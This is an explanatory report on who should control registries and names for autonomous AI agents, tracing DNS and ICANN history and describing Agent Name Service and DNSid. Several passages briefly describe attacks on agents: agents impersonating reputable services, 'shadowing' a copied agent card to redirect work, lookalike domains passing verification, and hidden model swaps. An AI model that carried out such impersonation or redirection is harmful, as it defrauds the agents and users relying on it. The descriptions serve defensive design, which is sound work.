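# Who should control registries of autonomous AI agents and their names

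## What is a registry of AI agents, and what power does it give?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with limited human direction. A registry of AI agents is the authoritative record of which agent names or identifiers exist and who holds each one. The organisation that runs it, the registry operator, can add, change or remove entries. Other companies' software may check the registry before dealing with an unfamiliar agent, which gives the operator some influence over which agents can do business and on what terms.

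Several groups are building such registries. In November the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took in Agent Name Service, an open standard that ties an agent's identity to an internet domain name. Eleven organisations support the project. Southern (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* that a coalition including Google and Microsoft had published draft rules for how agents find and verify tools online. Thirteen applicants are asking ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, for the right to run the new domain ending .agent.

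### Why an agent needs a name

Most agents work in a loop. As *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the program prompts a large language model for the next step, carries out that step with an outside tool or service, observes the result and prompts the model again. One of the steps can be a search for a new tool or another agent. Partway through a job, an agent may therefore find another agent that neither its user nor its developer chose.

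Inside one company this causes little trouble, because an administrator decides which agents are on the network. The problem is harder when a travel service wants to reach a hotel chain's booking agent, and harder still when an agent searches the open internet for anyone able to do a task. Official guidance has so far started with the easiest case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology project that will deal with agents inside enterprises and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work.

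Unfamiliar agents are a problem because an agent's description of itself is very weak evidence. Under the simplest arrangement, each agent publishes its own account of what it does, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that a malicious agent can then advertise itself as a financial adviser or copy the details of a reputable service. A stable name does not prevent this by itself, but it lets other people attach evidence to the agent, such as a proof of ownership, a history of past dealings or a complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reported that Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, has joined a project that aims to make it possible to identify who is behind an agent on the web.

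### Naming, discovery, identity and authorisation

People often use "registry" for systems that do different jobs. Naming settles which identifier belongs to whom. Discovery means finding an agent or finding out what a known agent offers. Identity here means proving a claim about who or what the agent is. Authorisation means deciding what the agent may do. A person similarly has a legal name, a phone book listing, a passport, and perhaps a power of attorney over a relative's bank account. These are separate, so a phone book listing doesn't prove that someone holds a power of attorney.

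Engineers who work on agents make similar distinctions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on agent discovery in October 2026. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026), covers how a program obtains basic public facts about an agent, such as how to reach it, and leaves ranking, identity management and trust evaluation to others. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) arranges the jobs as a stack, with the identifier at the bottom, the credentials that prove control of it above that, and authorisation higher up. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so a mistake about who holds a name can lead to the wrong decision about who may spend money.

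Products combine these jobs in different ways. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the Agent Network Protocol covers everything from finding an agent to talking to it, while other schemes do little more than map a name to a location. An operator that assigns the name, runs the search and vouches for the holder has more control, because an agent it cuts off loses all three at once.

A directory is a searchable list of agents and what they offer. It may rank or omit agents, and it need not assign names. Many systems that their makers call registries are directories in this sense. For example, A2A is a widely supported protocol that agents use to delegate work to one another, and the "curated registries" in its discovery guide are collections of agent descriptions that a client can search by skill.

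### The domain name system

The internet's best-established naming system is the domain name system (DNS), the hierarchy that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Several new agent registries build on it, and DNS shows how control over names can be split among organisations.

The root is at the top and determines which registries below it are recognised. According to IANA's *Root Zone Management*, IANA, a set of functions that ICANN oversees, assigns a manager to each top-level domain (TLD), the last part of a name, such as .com, and keeps the authoritative record of those managers. The company Verisign maintains the root's data file under an agreement with ICANN and distributes it to the twelve organisations that operate root servers. For a name like example.com, the root records only who runs .com and where to find that operator's servers.

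Below the root, each TLD has a registry operator that keeps the master database of names registered in that TLD. According to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), the operator also accepts registration requests and provides the servers that computers across the internet use to look up where each name points.

People usually buy domain names from a registrar, a business that sells registrations and passes them to the registry operator. ICANN has accredited more than two thousand registrars. The contract between registrar and customer governs fees, transfers and renewals, so a customer's dispute over a lapsed name often begins with the registrar and never reaches the registry operator.

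The customer, called the registrant, is the person or organisation that holds the name. Registrants must supply their own name, postal address, email address and phone number. They can create further names beneath the one they hold without asking anyone. For example, the holder of example.com can create payments.example.com, and the operator of .com will have no separate entry for it.

### Certificates and revocation

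A program uses a name to find where to connect, and a certificate helps it check what it has connected to. A certificate is a signed digital statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named holder, such as payments.example.com. The holder keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to answer a challenge that nobody without it could answer. The signature usually comes from a certificate authority, a company or non-profit that first checks whether the applicant controls the domain. Programs carry a list of the authorities they accept. Jimenez and colleagues note that a certificate for a domain does not establish trust in the agent behind it. A fraudster can obtain a valid certificate for a domain they own.

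Revocation is the withdrawal of a name, certificate or credential before it expires, for instance because a thief has copied the private key. A program that does not check for revocations will go on accepting the old certificate. For agents' own credentials, Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes with automatic renewal as an alternative, so that the issuer can stop an agent by declining to renew. This shifts power towards the issuer, because the agent needs its approval every few hours or days. At each renewal, the issuer can inspect the agent's software and surroundings and refuse.

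### Looking up payments.example.com

Suppose a travel agent program has found a hotel for its user and is going to pay through a payment agent at payments.example.com. The program's developer may have put that name in its settings, or the program may have searched a directory for agents that handle card payments and chosen one of the results.

The program begins with a DNS lookup. A root server points it to the servers for .com, which point it to the servers for example.com, and those return a network address for payments.example.com. In practice, much of this information comes from stored copies of earlier answers.

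Next the program fetches the payment agent's details. Under A2A, these are in an agent card, a small file at a fixed path on the agent's domain. The card describes who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The address for sending work can differ from the card's address, and attackers can exploit this. Ghumare describes a known trick, "shadowing", in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which clients send work.

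The program then checks the certificate. Under an early version of the A2A specification, clients should validate it against certificate authorities they trust. If the card is signed, the program can also check whether anyone has altered it since the key's owner signed it. A registry may offer further evidence. The home page of Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* shows three ticks beside the same name, payments.example.com, for an identity bound to a domain, a current registration, and proof that the agent holds the key. The service's design also includes a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not secretly changed or deleted.

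All this can succeed even when the payment agent is a swindle. The program must still decide, using rules set by its user or developer, whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. It might accept only payment agents on a list from the user's bank. The payment agent, in turn, must check that the traveller really did authorise this program to spend this much. It may also refuse unknown callers outright. For example, the documentation of Certified, a software package for certificate-based login, describes a server that checks each client's certificate against its own list of known clients before it reads any request.

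At nearly every step some organisation could have produced a different outcome.

| Step | Organisation | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the name | Directory | Left the payment agent out, placed it low in the results or shown a different card |
| DNS lookup | ICANN, through the root | Moved .com to another operator, or dropped it along with every name beneath it |
| DNS lookup | Registry operator of .com | Suspended, deleted or redirected example.com |
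| DNS lookup | Registrar | Refused the original sale or the renewal, or raised the fee |
| DNS lookup | Company hosting the domain's DNS settings | Changed the address for payments.example.com |
| Fetching the card | Web host | Taken the card offline or altered it |
| Checking the certificate | Certificate authority | Refused to issue the certificate, or revoked it |
| Checking the certificate | Developer of the travel program | Removed that authority from the accepted list |
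| Checking the registration | Agent registry | Marked the registration as no longer current |
| Deciding | The user's bank | Left the payment agent off its approved list |
| Deciding | Operator of the payment agent | Turned the travel program away |

Contracts or policies ordinarily forbid the use of many of these technical abilities. IANA, for example, checks requested changes to the root against policy and looks for consent, according to slides by Davies. The abilities also differ in precision. The operator of .com cannot single out payments.example.com, because it has no entry for that name. It can only act on example.com as a whole, so disabling the agent's name would also take down the company's website and email.

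### Six powers

The same few powers recur across the table. The operator of a registry or directory can admit or refuse an agent. If it assigns names, it decides who gets a name that two claimants want. It can also set a price, and that power grows with time, because a payment company whose name is in the settings of thousands of other programs will pay a lot to avoid changing it.

A registry's operator can inspect those who register. Registrars collect contact details, and an agent registry could require much more, such as proof of incorporation or evidence about the software that the agent runs. An operator that answers searches can also record who is looking for whom, which is commercially valuable in itself.

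Directories hold the power to rank agents, which may be the hardest power for outsiders to observe. Williams (2026), in *DNS-Centric Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, warns of opaque rules and of paid placement for less reputable agents. Williams works for Infoblox and co-authored a rival DNS-based proposal, but the concern applies even if directories act in good faith. The A2A guide allows registries to return different cards depending on who is asking. This has good uses, such as hiding internal agents from the public, but it also means that two clients can consult the same registry and see different results.

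Last, the operator can remove an entry. This takes away the agent's name or listing but doesn't necessarily stop its software from running. The operator can back all its other demands with the threat of removal.

### Why relying parties decide how much this matters

These powers affect an agent only indirectly, through relying parties, the people or programs that use a registry's record to decide whether to deal with the agent. If the travel program has the payment agent's address in its settings and never searches a directory, deleting the payment agent's entry from the directory has no effect on the travel program. A2A treats this kind of direct configuration as a normal way to connect agents that already have each other's details.

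Today there is often little to consult. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry and that developers must choose or build their own catalogue. Few websites publish descriptions for agents to read. In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, took the 200,000 most visited domains and removed categories that agents have little reason to visit, such as advertising servers. It found two of the newer kinds of description file, MCP Server Cards and API Catalogs, on fewer than 15 of the remaining sites combined. The count did not cover every format, but an operator who took over such listings today would control very little.

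*Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Farrel, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed settings as impractical at scale and across organisations, so using them to avoid a registry could quickly become less useful as agents multiply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which favours a DNS-based system, argues that whoever controls discovery controls which agents can be seen. It compares AI agents today to telephones without a universal phone book, where people can call only the numbers they already know. If one registry came into general use, its operator would have that control only over users with no other way to find an agent's address.

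The relying party also won't always know which registry it is using. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a test on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform in which a resolver, the program that answers searches, first collects entries from registries on a trusted list. It then filters the candidates by their registry's standing, their own status and their expiry date, and returns the rest for the requesting agent to check. The requester never sees the agents that were filtered out. In a system like this, the developer who picks the resolver in effect picks the registries too, on behalf of users who may never have heard of them.

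The DNS root is the extreme case. Programs can use a different root, but nearly all use the same one, so a decision made there affects almost everyone. An agent registry would come close to that position if the major payment networks or the most popular AI assistants refused to deal with unlisted agents.

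## How did control of domain names come to be settled?

Most of the internet relied on one DNS root before anyone had settled who controlled it. In the 1980s a few researchers on US government contracts ran the naming system, and hardly anyone else took an interest. Names became valuable in the mid-1990s, and for the next twenty years engineers, trademark owners, governments and a very profitable contractor argued over who should control them.

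### Jon Postel's lists

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a US military research network whose first sites went online in 1969. Its designers numbered the sites in the order they installed them, so UCLA, the first, had address 1. People wanted names instead, and engineers spent much of 1971 disagreeing about what to call each machine. They eventually let the network's information centre in California standardise the names. *The problem of future users*, an archival history of the domain name system, describes how Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the centre, kept track of the sites in a handwritten directory.

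The DNS went live in December 1984 and replaced the single list of machines with a hierarchy. Two of its designers had already defined a domain in legal-sounding terms, as "a region of jurisdiction for name assignment". They put a few broad categories, including .com, .edu and .gov, at the top of the hierarchy. They had no direct technical reason for choosing these, but ten years later businesses were competing for names in .com.

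Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the master lists of names and numbers, a job that became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. He decided which TLDs to create and chose who would run each country's domain. Postel (1994) set out his rules in *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation*. He described the manager of a TLD as a trustee with a duty to serve the community, and considered talk of "rights" and "ownership" inappropriate. IANA would generally change nothing unless the contending parties agreed. If two people claimed the same name, the registry should give each the other's contact details and otherwise stay out of the dispute.

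People disagreed about where Postel's authority came from. The US Defense Department paid for his work, which made him a government contractor. But the people who ran the network's computers also used his lists by choice, and some people saw that as the real basis of his authority. Mayo (1998) argued in the mailing-list post *DNS* that IANA's authority "comes from below" and owed little to its modest US funding. Nobody had to decide between these views while names were free and disputes were rare.

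### Network Solutions and the fees of 1995

Network Solutions, a Virginia company, was already doing most of the daily registration work by the time Postel wrote down his rules. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that had taken over funding for the civilian network, had hired it starting in January 1993. The NSF's original contract, *Network Information Services Manager(s) for NSFNET and the NREN* (1993), put the total cost at about $4.2 million through September 1998. Network Solutions became the only registry operator and registrar for .com, .org, .net and .edu.

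Registering domain names looked like clerical work. When the National Science Foundation asked for bids in 1992, the civilian network had 3,950 names and was adding 229 a month, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Thomas v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (D.C. Cir. 1999). By 1995 new customers were waiting up to five weeks, and the agency expected more than 20,000 registrations a month by the end of the year. Fewer than three percent of names belonged to universities or government bodies. In *The Internet Grows Up* (1995), the agency argued that it could no longer fund the whole service and that charging for names would make the internet less dependent on taxpayers.

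From 14 September 1995, Network Solutions charged $50 a year for each name and billed the first two years together. Under the National Science Foundation's *Cooperative Agreement No. NCR-9218742, Amendment No. 04* (1995), the company kept 70 percent and put the rest into a fund for the internet's "intellectual infrastructure". It needed the agency's approval to change the price. Two years later there were about 1.9 million names. If every holder had paid, the company's share would have been around $66 million a year, roughly sixteen times the original estimate for the entire contract.

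Customers sued, and in April 1998 a district court threw out most of their claims, including an antitrust claim, but held that the 30 percent share was a tax that Congress had never authorised. Within weeks Congress passed a law approving the charge retroactively. The D.C. Circuit accepted that approval, reasoning that Congress could have authorised the charge in the first place. Customers had little chance of avoiding the fee by switching to another provider, because only Network Solutions could register a name in .com and a business that left .com had to give up its address.

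Network Solutions also abandoned Postel's rule of staying out of disputes. It began to freeze a domain name when someone showed that they owned a trademark on the same word. This protected the company from lawsuits by trademark owners, who were usually richer than the people holding the names.

### The failed plan of 1997

Postel's own remedy for the monopoly was more competition. In May 1996 he proposed up to fifty new registries, each with up to three TLDs of its own. Other engineers criticised the plan. After months of redrafting, IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet standards, handed the problem to a committee. Two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization, took part.

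The committee's plan is usually called the gTLD-MoU, short for a memorandum of understanding on generic top-level domains, such as .com, which do not belong to a country. It would have added seven of these domains, and competing registrars around the world would have sold names in all of them. According to the ITU, a neutral company under contract to the registrars would have run the registry. Trademark disputes would have gone to mediation and arbitration. Today's system separates registrars from the registry operator in a similar way.

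About eighty organisations signed the plan in Geneva on 1 May 1997, according to Crocker's report from the ceremony, *a view of Geneva meeting* (1997). By September about 150 had signed, including Deutsche Telekom and the US carrier MCI, but Irving (1997), a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that only one government had joined. The Los Angeles Times (1997) had already reported that the United States, the European Commission and important internet providers were holding back. Network Solutions stood to lose its monopoly, and SUNS (1997), a trade and development bulletin, reported that the company was presenting the plan as an attempt to take internet governance away from America.

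That campaign was self-interested, but the plan had other problems. Businesses complained that engineers had dominated the drafting, and trademark owners thought the plan imposed too much on them. The organisers could collect signatures worldwide, but they still needed somebody to add the seven new domains to the root.

In 1997, it was unclear who could add top-level domains (TLDs) to the root. That March, the company PGP Media asked Network Solutions to add about 530. Network Solutions replied that only IANA could approve additions, and PGP Media sued. IANA then said it had no authority over Network Solutions and no power to create new domains without a consensus of the internet community. When Network Solutions asked the NSF for guidance, the agency ordered it to add no TLDs while the government reviewed its policy.

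### Postel redirects the root servers

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the root servers that neither Network Solutions nor the US government controlled. He asked them to copy the root file from his server instead of from Network Solutions' server, and most did. His server was still copying the company's file, so internet users would not have noticed a difference, but the change would have let him add TLDs on his own later.

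Ira Magaziner, who led internet policy in the Clinton White House, told Postel to undo the change. Postel complied and called the episode a test. Magaziner later recalled warning him that redirecting the root could lead to criminal charges, although it is unclear under what law.

The operators' response supports Mayo's view, since they followed Postel without any legal duty. But Postel, the most respected person in the field, backed down after only an objection from the government, and his institute depended on government contracts. That October the Commerce Department, which had taken over the NSF's agreement with Network Solutions, put its control of the root in writing. The company promised not to change the root without the department's written approval.

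### The Green Paper and the White Paper

Two days after Postel's email, the Commerce Department published its own proposal, known as the Green Paper. Under this plan, a new private non-profit would take over the DNS, and the US government would add up to five TLDs itself during the transition. The department received more than 650 comments. Most commenters who addressed new domains wanted the non-profit to decide on them.

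The department conceded this point. In June its telecommunications agency, NTIA, issued the White Paper, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). The paper invited the internet's "stakeholders" to form the corporation themselves. The corporation was to follow four principles: stability, competition, private bottom-up coordination and representation. Government officials would not sit on its board as representatives, and its rules should protect it from capture by "a self-interested faction". The United States planned to withdraw by 30 September 2000.

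The main argument for a single coordinator was stability. Without one authoritative root, two registries could give the same name to different holders, and an email to that name might reach either of them. This was a practical worry because rival roots such as AlterNIC already existed, though only a fraction of users could see their names. A small minority of commenters replied that the DNS did not technically need an authoritative root to be stable. Burr, defending the policy before a House subcommittee, described support for a new non-profit as nearly unanimous. That is good evidence of what people who followed the subject wanted, though most internet users had probably never heard of the consultation.

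NTIA acknowledged that its policy did not have the force of law, and Congress never passed a statute to create the new body. The law professor Michael Froomkin thought this was a serious defect. In *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (2000), he argued that the Commerce Department was using a private company to make rules in place of a government agency. In his view, the department was either evading the law that requires agencies to give notice of their rules, take comments and answer to courts, or unconstitutionally giving public power to a private body. He proposed dividing the namespace among a transnational group of "policy partners" instead.

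### ICANN's founding

Postel and his lawyer drafted the bylaws and recruited the first board in private. They looked for respected people who had not taken sides, so the directors knew little about domain names. They expected Postel to supply the expertise as chief technical officer. He died on 16 October 1998, before the department had recognised ICANN, and the new organisation lost the person most of its supporters trusted.

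On 25 November the department signed an agreement under which ICANN would test whether a private body could run the DNS, which in practice meant running it. The department could end the arrangement with 120 days' notice. Network Solutions refused to recognise ICANN for another year. Its government contract was unclear about who owned the customer database, and the company used this as leverage, along with an implied threat to start its own root. RIPE's *Status of Transition from USG*, a timeline of the handover, dates the agreements between Network Solutions and ICANN to 10 November 1999. Network Solutions recognised ICANN's authority and got to keep the .com registry for years.

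These contracts turned ICANN into something like a regulator. Registry operators needed a place in the root and registrars needed to sell names that worked, so both had to accept ICANN's terms and pass many of them on to their customers. This is how the UDRP, a private procedure for trademark disputes, came to bind people who had never dealt with ICANN.

The Cato Institute's *Internet Needs Independence Day* complained that ICANN spent $5.9 million on the same job Postel had done with two staff and $250,000, and asked where ICANN's authority came from. The budget comparison is a little unfair, since Postel had kept out of trademark disputes and did not have to supervise competing registrars. But it was reasonable to ask about authority, because registrants who disliked ICANN's rules could not vote out its board or take their .com names elsewhere.

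ICANN's supporters pointed out that the likely alternatives were worse. The Clinton administration feared that national regulators or the ITU would make the internet less free, and it thought a global system of contracts would avoid this. Charles Mok, a long-time participant in ICANN, argues in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that the resulting system is imperfect but works. He adds that domain name fees gave it a steady income, which also paid for open participation.

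### The election of 2000

The White Paper had called for an elected board, though its wording allowed methods other than a public vote. The Commerce Department made its approval of ICANN conditional on creating a membership with some role in choosing directors. In the interview *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance who had campaigned for elections, says that ICANN first delayed the vote and then reduced the number of seats.

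In 2000, internet users around the world finally elected five directors. They included Karl Auerbach, a prominent critic of ICANN, and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to Mueller, the rest of the board isolated the critics and kept them out of its decisions. ICANN later abolished the elections, as its own rules allowed.

ICANN had some reason to be wary of elections. The internet had no membership roll, so the electorate was whoever signed up, and a company or a national campaign could sign up a lot of people. Mueller concedes that the legal department's wish to shield ICANN from disruption "wasn't entirely unreasonable", but thinks the lawyers took it to an extreme. ICANN offered working groups, comment periods and advisory committees instead of votes. These were open to anyone, but participants gained no power to dismiss a director.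 Mueller also concedes that taking part requires time and money, which favours specialists and companies with a stake in the outcome.

### Why the United States stayed, and why it left

The United States did not withdraw by September 2000, partly because US officials did not trust an organisation as unstable as ICANN to run the root alone, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New Book* (2025), a summary of Mueller's history of the period. Other governments objected to this continued US control at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in two parts in 2003 and 2005, because it gave one state a special power over a supposedly private, global body.

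The Commerce Department could refuse a change to the root, and in theory it could have ordered the removal of another country's domain. But it could have done this only once at most, because root servers abroad would almost certainly have stopped copying the US root file. Other governments still disliked depending on the US not to use this power.

Two events put pressure on the United States to give up its control of ICANN. At an ITU conference in late 2012, governments repeatedly criticized it for advocating private governance while keeping its hold over ICANN. Then in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Mueller notes that the surveillance had nothing to do with control of ICANN, but people understandably connected the two. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would end its contract with ICANN. The next month Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference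 where governments, businesses and civil society groups lined up at separate microphones and took turns to speak.

Some opponents, including Senator Ted Cruz and his allies, said that the United States was giving the internet to Russia and China, and that censorship would follow. Others worried about ICANN's accountability. CircleID's *ICANN's Uncertain State* (2014) pointed out that this was a pressing question because ICANN had an operating budget above $180 million and didn't depend on any government for money. While the US contract existed, the US government could at least threaten to give ICANN's job to someone else.

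The United States therefore made reform a condition of leaving, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN's new bylaws created the Empowered Community, made up of five groups. They speak for the regional bodies that hand out network addresses, the operators of country domains, the businesses and non-profits involved in generic domains, individual users, and governments. Acting together, the groups can:

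- reject ICANN's budget, its strategic plans and ordinary changes to its bylaws
- block changes to the most important bylaws, which need their consent
- remove a single director or recall the whole board
- take the board to an independent review with binding results

Recalling the whole board normally requires the support of four of the five groups. The Empowered Community also has legal standing, so it can go to a California court if the board ignores it.

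The board had ended public elections on its own authority. It can't abolish these new checks that way, because they are in bylaws it can't change alone. This is an improvement, though someone who only owns a domain name still has no vote and must work through one of the five groups, all of which have their own agendas.

### What carries over to agents

The clearest parallel to agent registries is the contract with Network Solutions. In 1993 hardly anyone cared who owned the customer database, but by 1998 owning it was worth a great deal of money. The founders of an agent registry could decide now who owns its records and who receives them if the operator leaves or is replaced. This would be much harder once thousands of companies depend on the registry and the operator has something to sell.

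In *Domain Requirements* (Postel and Reynolds, 1984), the DNS's designers required each domain to name a "responsible person" who would answer for the behaviour of its machines. Organisations often named vice presidents and senior researchers. *The problem of future users* quotes Feinler's complaint in 1985 that these people "either forget or outright refuse to do the job". The responsible people also had to renew their users' passwords every six months, but many let their own expire and then couldn't renew anyone else's. By the end of 1986 the designers had given the work to the administrators who ran the machines. Agent credentials that expire every few hours would similarly need to be renewed by someone who runs the agents' software, or by an automated process that someone monitors.

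The main difference is that the DNS already had a root in general use when the fight over it began. Everyone was competing to control the same small file, and the losers still had to use it. Agent registries have no such file, so a company that dislikes one registry can use another or start its own. Programs can tell identical names apart if they also record which registry issued them. There may also be less demand for a single system. Mok observes that people once aspired to "one world, one Internet", and doubts that anyone sane wants one world with one AI. He is writing about AI governance in general, but his point applies to registries as long as their users have real alternatives.

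Agent registries also have no overseer with the power the US government had over domain names. Postel and Network Solutions both worked under federal contracts, so the government could order Postel to retreat and push the company into a deal with ICANN. No single body pays for the rival agent registries. The Linux Foundation hosts Agent Name Service but can't order Google or Microsoft to use it. If the registries start issuing conflicting records, their operators will have to negotiate or wait for customers to settle on one registry.

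Registries built on domain names are a partial exception, because they rely on the DNS root, which is governed under the 2016 settlement. The future operator of .agent, for example, will need a contract with ICANN, whose board the Empowered Community can hold to account. But the Empowered Community has no such power over a company that builds a directory of agents on top of those names and decides which ones to show.

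## How would agents be named through the domain name system?

A domain holder can already give an agent a name such as payments.example.com, but other companies' software can learn very little from the name alone. Several groups want to publish more information alongside it in the DNS, such as the agent's public key, the organisation responsible for it, or how to connect to it.

The DNS can hold information about agents because it stores more than network addresses. Domain holders can also publish text records, which are short strings that any program can look up. Email already depends on these records through a standard called DKIM, in which a company publishes a public key and mail servers use it to check messages signed in the company's name. Some of the new proposals copy this method.

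An attacker who can forge DNS answers could replace the published key with their own. DNSSEC, an extension to the DNS, lets domain holders sign their records so that programs can detect forgeries. Many domains don't use it, and the proposals differ on whether to require it for agents.

### How Agent Name Service registers an agent

Agent Name Service (ANS) has a broader scope than competing systems. Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai led the early work, according to his statement in *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI* (Sugue, 2026). GoDaddy, which sells domain names, then became the main company behind it. In April, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) set out the second version of the design in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, where they call the registry operator a "registration authority".

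To register its payment agent, a company would send the registry operator the agent's domain name, a version number and at least one address where other programs can reach the agent. It could also add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that identifies an organisation regardless of which domains it uses.

The registry operator then tests whether the company controls payments.example.com by giving the company a random value that it must publish in the DNS or on its website. Many certificate authorities run the same automated test before issuing a website certificate.

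The agent gets two certificates. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate, which covers payments.example.com as a website's certificate would. The identity certificate covers the agent's full ANS name, ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, which includes the version number. The agent presents the identity certificate when it calls another agent.

Industry rules forbid public certificate authorities from putting this kind of name in a certificate, so a private authority, which the registry operator may run itself, has to issue the identity certificate. Other programs can check the certificate only if they have installed that authority's root certificate, which is used to verify all the certificates the authority issues. The ANS software kit installs the root certificate automatically, so whoever maintains the kit influences which registries developers' programs will accept.

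Before handing over the certificates, the registry operator enters the registration in a transparency log. The log is a Merkle tree. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. Changing any old entry would change this final fingerprint. To prove that one entry is in a log of *n* entries, the log's operator supplies about log₂ *n* fingerprints. For a billion entries that is about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte. The log's operator signs each new final fingerprint, and anyone can check that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

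Finally, the company publishes DNS records that the registry operator drafted for it. One gives the agent's protocol and the location of its card, and another links to the agent's entry in the log.

The company has to repeat most of this whenever it changes the agent's software, even for a one-line fix. The software kit reduces the work to a single command, and the old version can stay active while clients move to the new one. But the number of registrations could be enormous. Courtney and colleagues set a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registry operator. Bladel (2026), in slides for GoDaddy, estimated that there will be more than a billion agents on the internet by 2030. At 1,000 an hour, one operator would need about 114 years to register a billion agents once.

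### Bronze, Silver and Gold

A program that connects to the payment agent can verify it at one of three levels. At Bronze, the program validates the server certificate, as a web browser would. At Silver, it also compares the certificate's fingerprint with one the company has published in DNS records signed with DNSSEC. This catches a forger who has tricked a certificate authority but doesn't control the domain's DNS. At Gold, the program also confirms that the registration is in the transparency log.

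These levels describe what the program checked, so two programs dealing with the same agent can reach different levels. The level can also drop without the program's developer choosing it. If the domain doesn't use DNSSEC, the program has to rely on the ordinary certificate check. If the program can't reach the log and the agent hasn't supplied a signed receipt from it, the program falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log could exploit this, so a program that handles large payments might do better to stop than to fall back.

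Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with two frauds, but it only partly prevents either. In the first, a company's payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and an attacker has registered a lookalike domain with a valid certificate. ANS makes the fraud a little harder, because a fake agent without a registration would fail the Gold check. But because the attacker controls the lookalike domain, they can pass the domain test, obtain both certificates and get an entry in the log, and the fake agent then passes the Gold check too. The payment agent needs other evidence, such as the supplier's Legal Entity Identifier or a record of the domain it used last time.

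In the second fraud, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its AI model. ANS requires a new registration for the change, but the supplier can hide it by not registering, because the registry operator can't see what software the supplier is running. The ANS paper claims only that its mechanisms "prove which version was declared and when", and it leaves checks on running software to future work.

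If one organisation runs both the registry and the log, it could invent registrations with no independent check. The proposed remedy is to publish the log's fingerprints on a public distributed ledger that the organisation does not control. This would stop it from changing past entries, though it could still add false ones.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's review

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, noted in a June 2026 review of ANS that trust in it still depends on the DNS and on certificate authorities. The designers deliberately reused systems that companies already run, but this exposes ANS to their failures. An attacker who breaks into the account that manages example.com's DNS can pass the domain test as easily as the owner can.

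One safeguard in the April design could help someone who steals a domain. If a new provider registers a version of an agent on a domain where another provider has an active registration, the registry operator must revoke the earlier one. This makes sense after the domain is sold, but after a theft it would replace the real owner's agent with the thief's.

The review also found that the reference code used mock cryptography for demonstration, according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*. A developer who copied that code would have had an insecure system that looked secure. GoDaddy had started a separate implementation in May, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, with a registry, a transparency log and a program that verifies records offline. The ANS project now offers an implementation with these parts as its reference code. Developers can run the registry and log on their own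 machines, register an agent and verify the receipt. This appears to resolve the problem of mock cryptography, although an outside review of the new code would be better evidence.

Other changes have made the standard less demanding. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, compared the project's announcements with its documents as they stood on 19 November. The identity certificate, which the April draft required for every registration, had become optional, as had the DNS record that the Silver check relies on. The project had postponed support for Legal Entity Identifiers, which would have helped against lookalike domains. It supported two other kinds of identifier, but one relies on control of a website and the other on possession of a key, and a fraudster can have both.

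Lower requirements make ANS easier to adopt, and a registry with few agents isn't much use. But people will then be able to infer less about an agent from its registration. According to Le Fil IA, a program that checks registrations offline may also keep accepting a revoked agent for up to two hours and ten minutes.

### DNSid and the accountable party

DNSid has the narrower purpose of recording who is responsible for an agent. It comes from Identity Digital, which runs the registries for many TLDs. Domain Name Wire's *Identity Digital to offer birth certificates for AI agents* (2026) explains the company's analogy to a birth certificate, which doesn't open a bank account but is needed to get the documents that do. In September, Identity Digital spun the project out as a separate company called Known. Vint Cerf has joined the project's advisory board.

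Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, describes a single text record, which for the payment agent would be at _dnsid.payments.example.com. The record identifies the accountable party by a domain that the party controls. It links to that party's public key and to the agent's public key, current status and history log.

The accountable party signs the record with its key, so that others can detect tampering even if the domain doesn't use DNSSEC. The agent uses a separate key to answer challenges and sign its work. The accountable party therefore doesn't have to store its own, more important key with the agent, where someone who hijacked the agent's software might find it.

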